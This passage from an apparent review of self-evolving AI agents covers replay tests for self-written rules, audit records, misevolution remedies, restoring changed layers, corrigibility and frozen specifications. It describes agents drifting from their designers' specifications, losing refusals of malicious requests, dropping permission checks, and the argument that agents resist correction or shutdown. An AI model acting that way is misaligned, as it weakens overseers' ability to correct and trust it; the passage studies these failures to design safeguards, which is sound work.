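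4. **Validate.** The program replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that include something the agent did well. The rule is in effect during the replay.

The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and doesn't lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the system with four models on three benchmarks, which cover everyday apps, command-line work and customer service. The program kept 1,244 of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed. Replays settled 803 of these decisions.

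| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The failure improved and nothing else got measurably worse | 420 | Kept |
| The failure improved but a protected case got worse | 211 | Rejected |
| The failure did not improve | 172 | Rejected |

A third of the 631 rules that helped with the failure they addressed made something else worse. A program that tested each rule only against that failure would have kept all 631.

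Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless. The test compares four scores in each of five sessions, and a drop in any of these twenty comparisons is enough to reject a rule. If chance alone produced such a drop 2% of the time, independently in each comparison, a harmless rule would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The researchers did not measure how often repeating a replay gives the same verdict. The test can also miss real harm because it covers at most two protected cases.

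The agents' average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The largest was an increase from 0.701 to 0.723. The study did not include a comparison with agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the improvement may come from writing rules rather than testing them. The system also raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

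The program could not use replay for the command-line tasks, because that would have required rebuilding the whole environment for each rule. It instead checked whether the failure recurred over the next three sessions. This weaker test has no protected cases, and it rejected no rules.

A set of rules can also perform badly even if each rule passed the test individually. On the app tasks, one model's advantage over the unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed. The rules may have conflicted, or the growing collection may have made the relevant ones harder to find. A second safeguard re-tested the whole set, but it replayed only past failures and checked for drops of 0.05 in single cases, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

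The scores measure success at tasks, which is their main limitation for protecting the designers' specification. A rule that led the coding assistant to stop asking about the database might pass easily, since the work would go faster. Designers could add protected cases for the specification, such as a session in which the assistant correctly paused to ask. The same test would then reject rules that weaken the instruction, provided the case comes up in the replay.

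### Limiting and recording self-edits

The two gates for self-edits include a limit on how flexible an agent's rules may become, because a very flexible learner can fit its evidence without learning anything general. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the gates, point out that this also applies to human corrections. People can supply only a limited number, and a very flexible agent can absorb each one as a special case. An agent corrected for changing the customer database without asking may learn to ask only about that database. Flexibility therefore has to stay low relative to the number of corrections available.

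The supporting experiment is weak evidence for this. On a synthetic classification task, one learner stopped training at a set budget and another trained well beyond it. Both were about 92% accurate. After the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on held-out correction data and the second by 0.0044, but the reported spread in each result was more than five times the difference between them. The two learners also had the same capacity, so the experiment compares amounts of training and does not test a capacity limit. For an agent that edits only text, the nearest equivalent would be a cap on the number of active rules, and the decline with 70 rules is a reason to try one.

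Designers can also limit the ways an agent can change. Xie argues that if every structural change has to pass through a small set of operations, people need to watch only those operations, and can authorise, audit or revoke a change at each one. A change to the operations must either leave these controls working or appear in the record, so that oversight carries over to the next generation. Dalek follows this plan, but its record doesn't cover files that a part reads or writes directly.

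Such a record can show who wrote the current copy of an instruction, and therefore whether the agent has taken over maintaining it, but not whether newer notes have come to outweigh it, because each note may be a legitimate entry.

The record is more useful if it includes each rule's status as well as its text, such as whether it is a safety rule and whether it is still in force. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a note that begins as "retry with a shorter plan". After several failures, the agent rewrites it to require confirmation before any action on an external account. The note is now a safety rule, but an agent that still files it as a performance tip might discard it when it next clears out its notes. Conversely, if a newer memory replaces a permission and nothing marks the old one as expired, the agent may later retrieve the old one and act on it.

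### Adding warnings and removing causes

In their study of misevolution, Shao and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. They gave one self-trained model a further round of safety training. For the other agents, they added a warning to the prompt:

| What had changed | Remedy | Measure | Before self-evolution | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further safety training | Safe responses | Higher than with the remedy | 59.5% | 62.75% |
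| Memory of past work | "For reference only", decide independently | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memories with ratings | The same | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Tell the selection step to consider safety | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The two warning prompts about memory and the one about workflow each recovered between 24% and 28% of what the agents had lost. A warning adds text but leaves the memories or the workflow in place, so they still compete with it. Adding to a specification evidently helps, but not very much, when newer constraints outweigh it.

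A warning was more effective for tools that other people had written. When told to assess a software project before turning it into a tool, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the malicious projects, up from 7.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5%, up from 2.7%. Both models still accepted nearly a third. For tools the agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning the code before saving it and having a second model judge each reuse, but they did not test this.

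Removing the cause works better where it is possible. The memory agent's refusal rate was 99.4% without the memories, so deleting them would restore that rate, but the agent would also lose the strategies it had learned from its work.

### Restoring every affected layer

Restoring the visible text alone may not bring back an agent's earlier behaviour. In Tallam's first experiment, about two-thirds of a behavioural change remained after someone restored the original self-description, although the users' requests may explain part of that. More generally, if an agent's notes and rules produce each other (closure), restoring only the rules leaves notes that can help to rebuild the unwanted version. Recovering the earlier behaviour also requires restoring everything else that changed, including tools, and weights if they were trained on the agent's output.

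Tallam offers a formula for deciding which layers need the most attention:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects everything else, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe one. Each runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, a self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because people can read it and restore it. Memory scores 0.61, and changes in weights score 0.90. The input values are guesses, so only the broad ordering is informative.

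Tallam also advises setting the pace of review by the deepest layer that is changing. This could be too slow if followed literally, since an agent may write notes every day but retrain only once a month. A safer rule is to review the notes before each training run uses them, while people can still delete a bad one.

Fully restoring the assistant to its state of three months ago removes the user's legitimate corrections along with the unwanted rules. A record of which notes led to which rules would let someone remove only the affected rules. Restoration also can't reverse effects outside the system it covers, such as an email the agent has already sent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* therefore recommends requiring authorisation for actions with serious consequences and setting physical or spending limits on them.

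### Accepting correction

All these measures work better if the agent doesn't resist them. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it by changing its instructions, retraining it or shutting it down. The argument for goal preservation implies that a rational agent won't allow this by default, because it expects to achieve less of its current goal if it is corrected.

Some developers now write corrigibility into the specification. For example, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft for the company's own models, bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) connects the draft with growing concern in the industry about who will control future AI. Such rules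 can still lapse in the same four ways as any other part of a specification.

An agent may also accept every correction yet hardly change. Wang and colleagues call this structural incorrigibility, because it comes from how the agent learns and can occur without the agent resisting. They propose testing for it by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections didn't mention. To keep the agent responsive, designers could reserve some of its capacity for corrections and shield it from ordinary training. This may reduce performance somewhat, a trade-off Wang and colleagues compare to the distance a driver keeps for braking.

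No set of corrections covers every situation, so keeping the designers' specification in force depends largely on how far trained principles carry over to new situations. Wang and colleagues argue that a self-modifying agent can keep following its trained principles in familiar tests after it has stopped applying them to unfamiliar cases. An agent that writes its own notes and rules keeps creating situations its training didn't include, so its designers can't assume that the principles in its weights will carry over to all of them.

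### For and against freezing the specification

A specification that nobody can change gives people a fixed text to compare later versions with and a known state to restore. The agent can't weaken it through many small edits, and nobody can persuade the agent to drop it.

A frozen specification also preserves its mistakes. Dias Ferreira notes that what people want has to be translated into goals, limits and priorities before an agent can act on it, and the translation may be wrong from the start. A correct instruction can also go out of date, as "use pnpm" does when the team changes its package manager. Even if the text stays the same, its effect can change, because newer notes can outweigh it and a retrained model can interpret it differently.

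These are arguments for letting people correct the specification, not for letting the agent drift away from it. In the drift model, let m be the distance between the specification and what the designers really wanted. If the agent stays exactly at the specification, its squared distance from the right goal is m². If it drifts freely for t edits, the average squared distance is

m² + tσ²

Random drift is as likely to lead away from the right goal as towards it, so on average it adds new errors to the original one. Self-edits can improve on a mistaken specification only if something steers them towards what the designers wanted, and that requires evidence the specification doesn't contain.

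A more workable arrangement is to let the specification's content change but keep the procedure for changing it fixed. The coding assistant could propose a new version of the database instruction, with the reasons and the results of a replay, but only an authorised person could put it into effect. The old version would stay on file. This satisfies both conditions for being in force, because the agent's activity still can't alter the text.

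The arrangement depends on people finding out that something is wrong, and a faulty specification can prevent that. If the assistant's instructions are to report only failed builds, nobody will hear about faulty builds that passed their tests, so nobody will think to correct the instruction. Designers therefore need a source of information about the agent's work that the specification doesn't control, such as regularly inspecting randomly chosen sessions.
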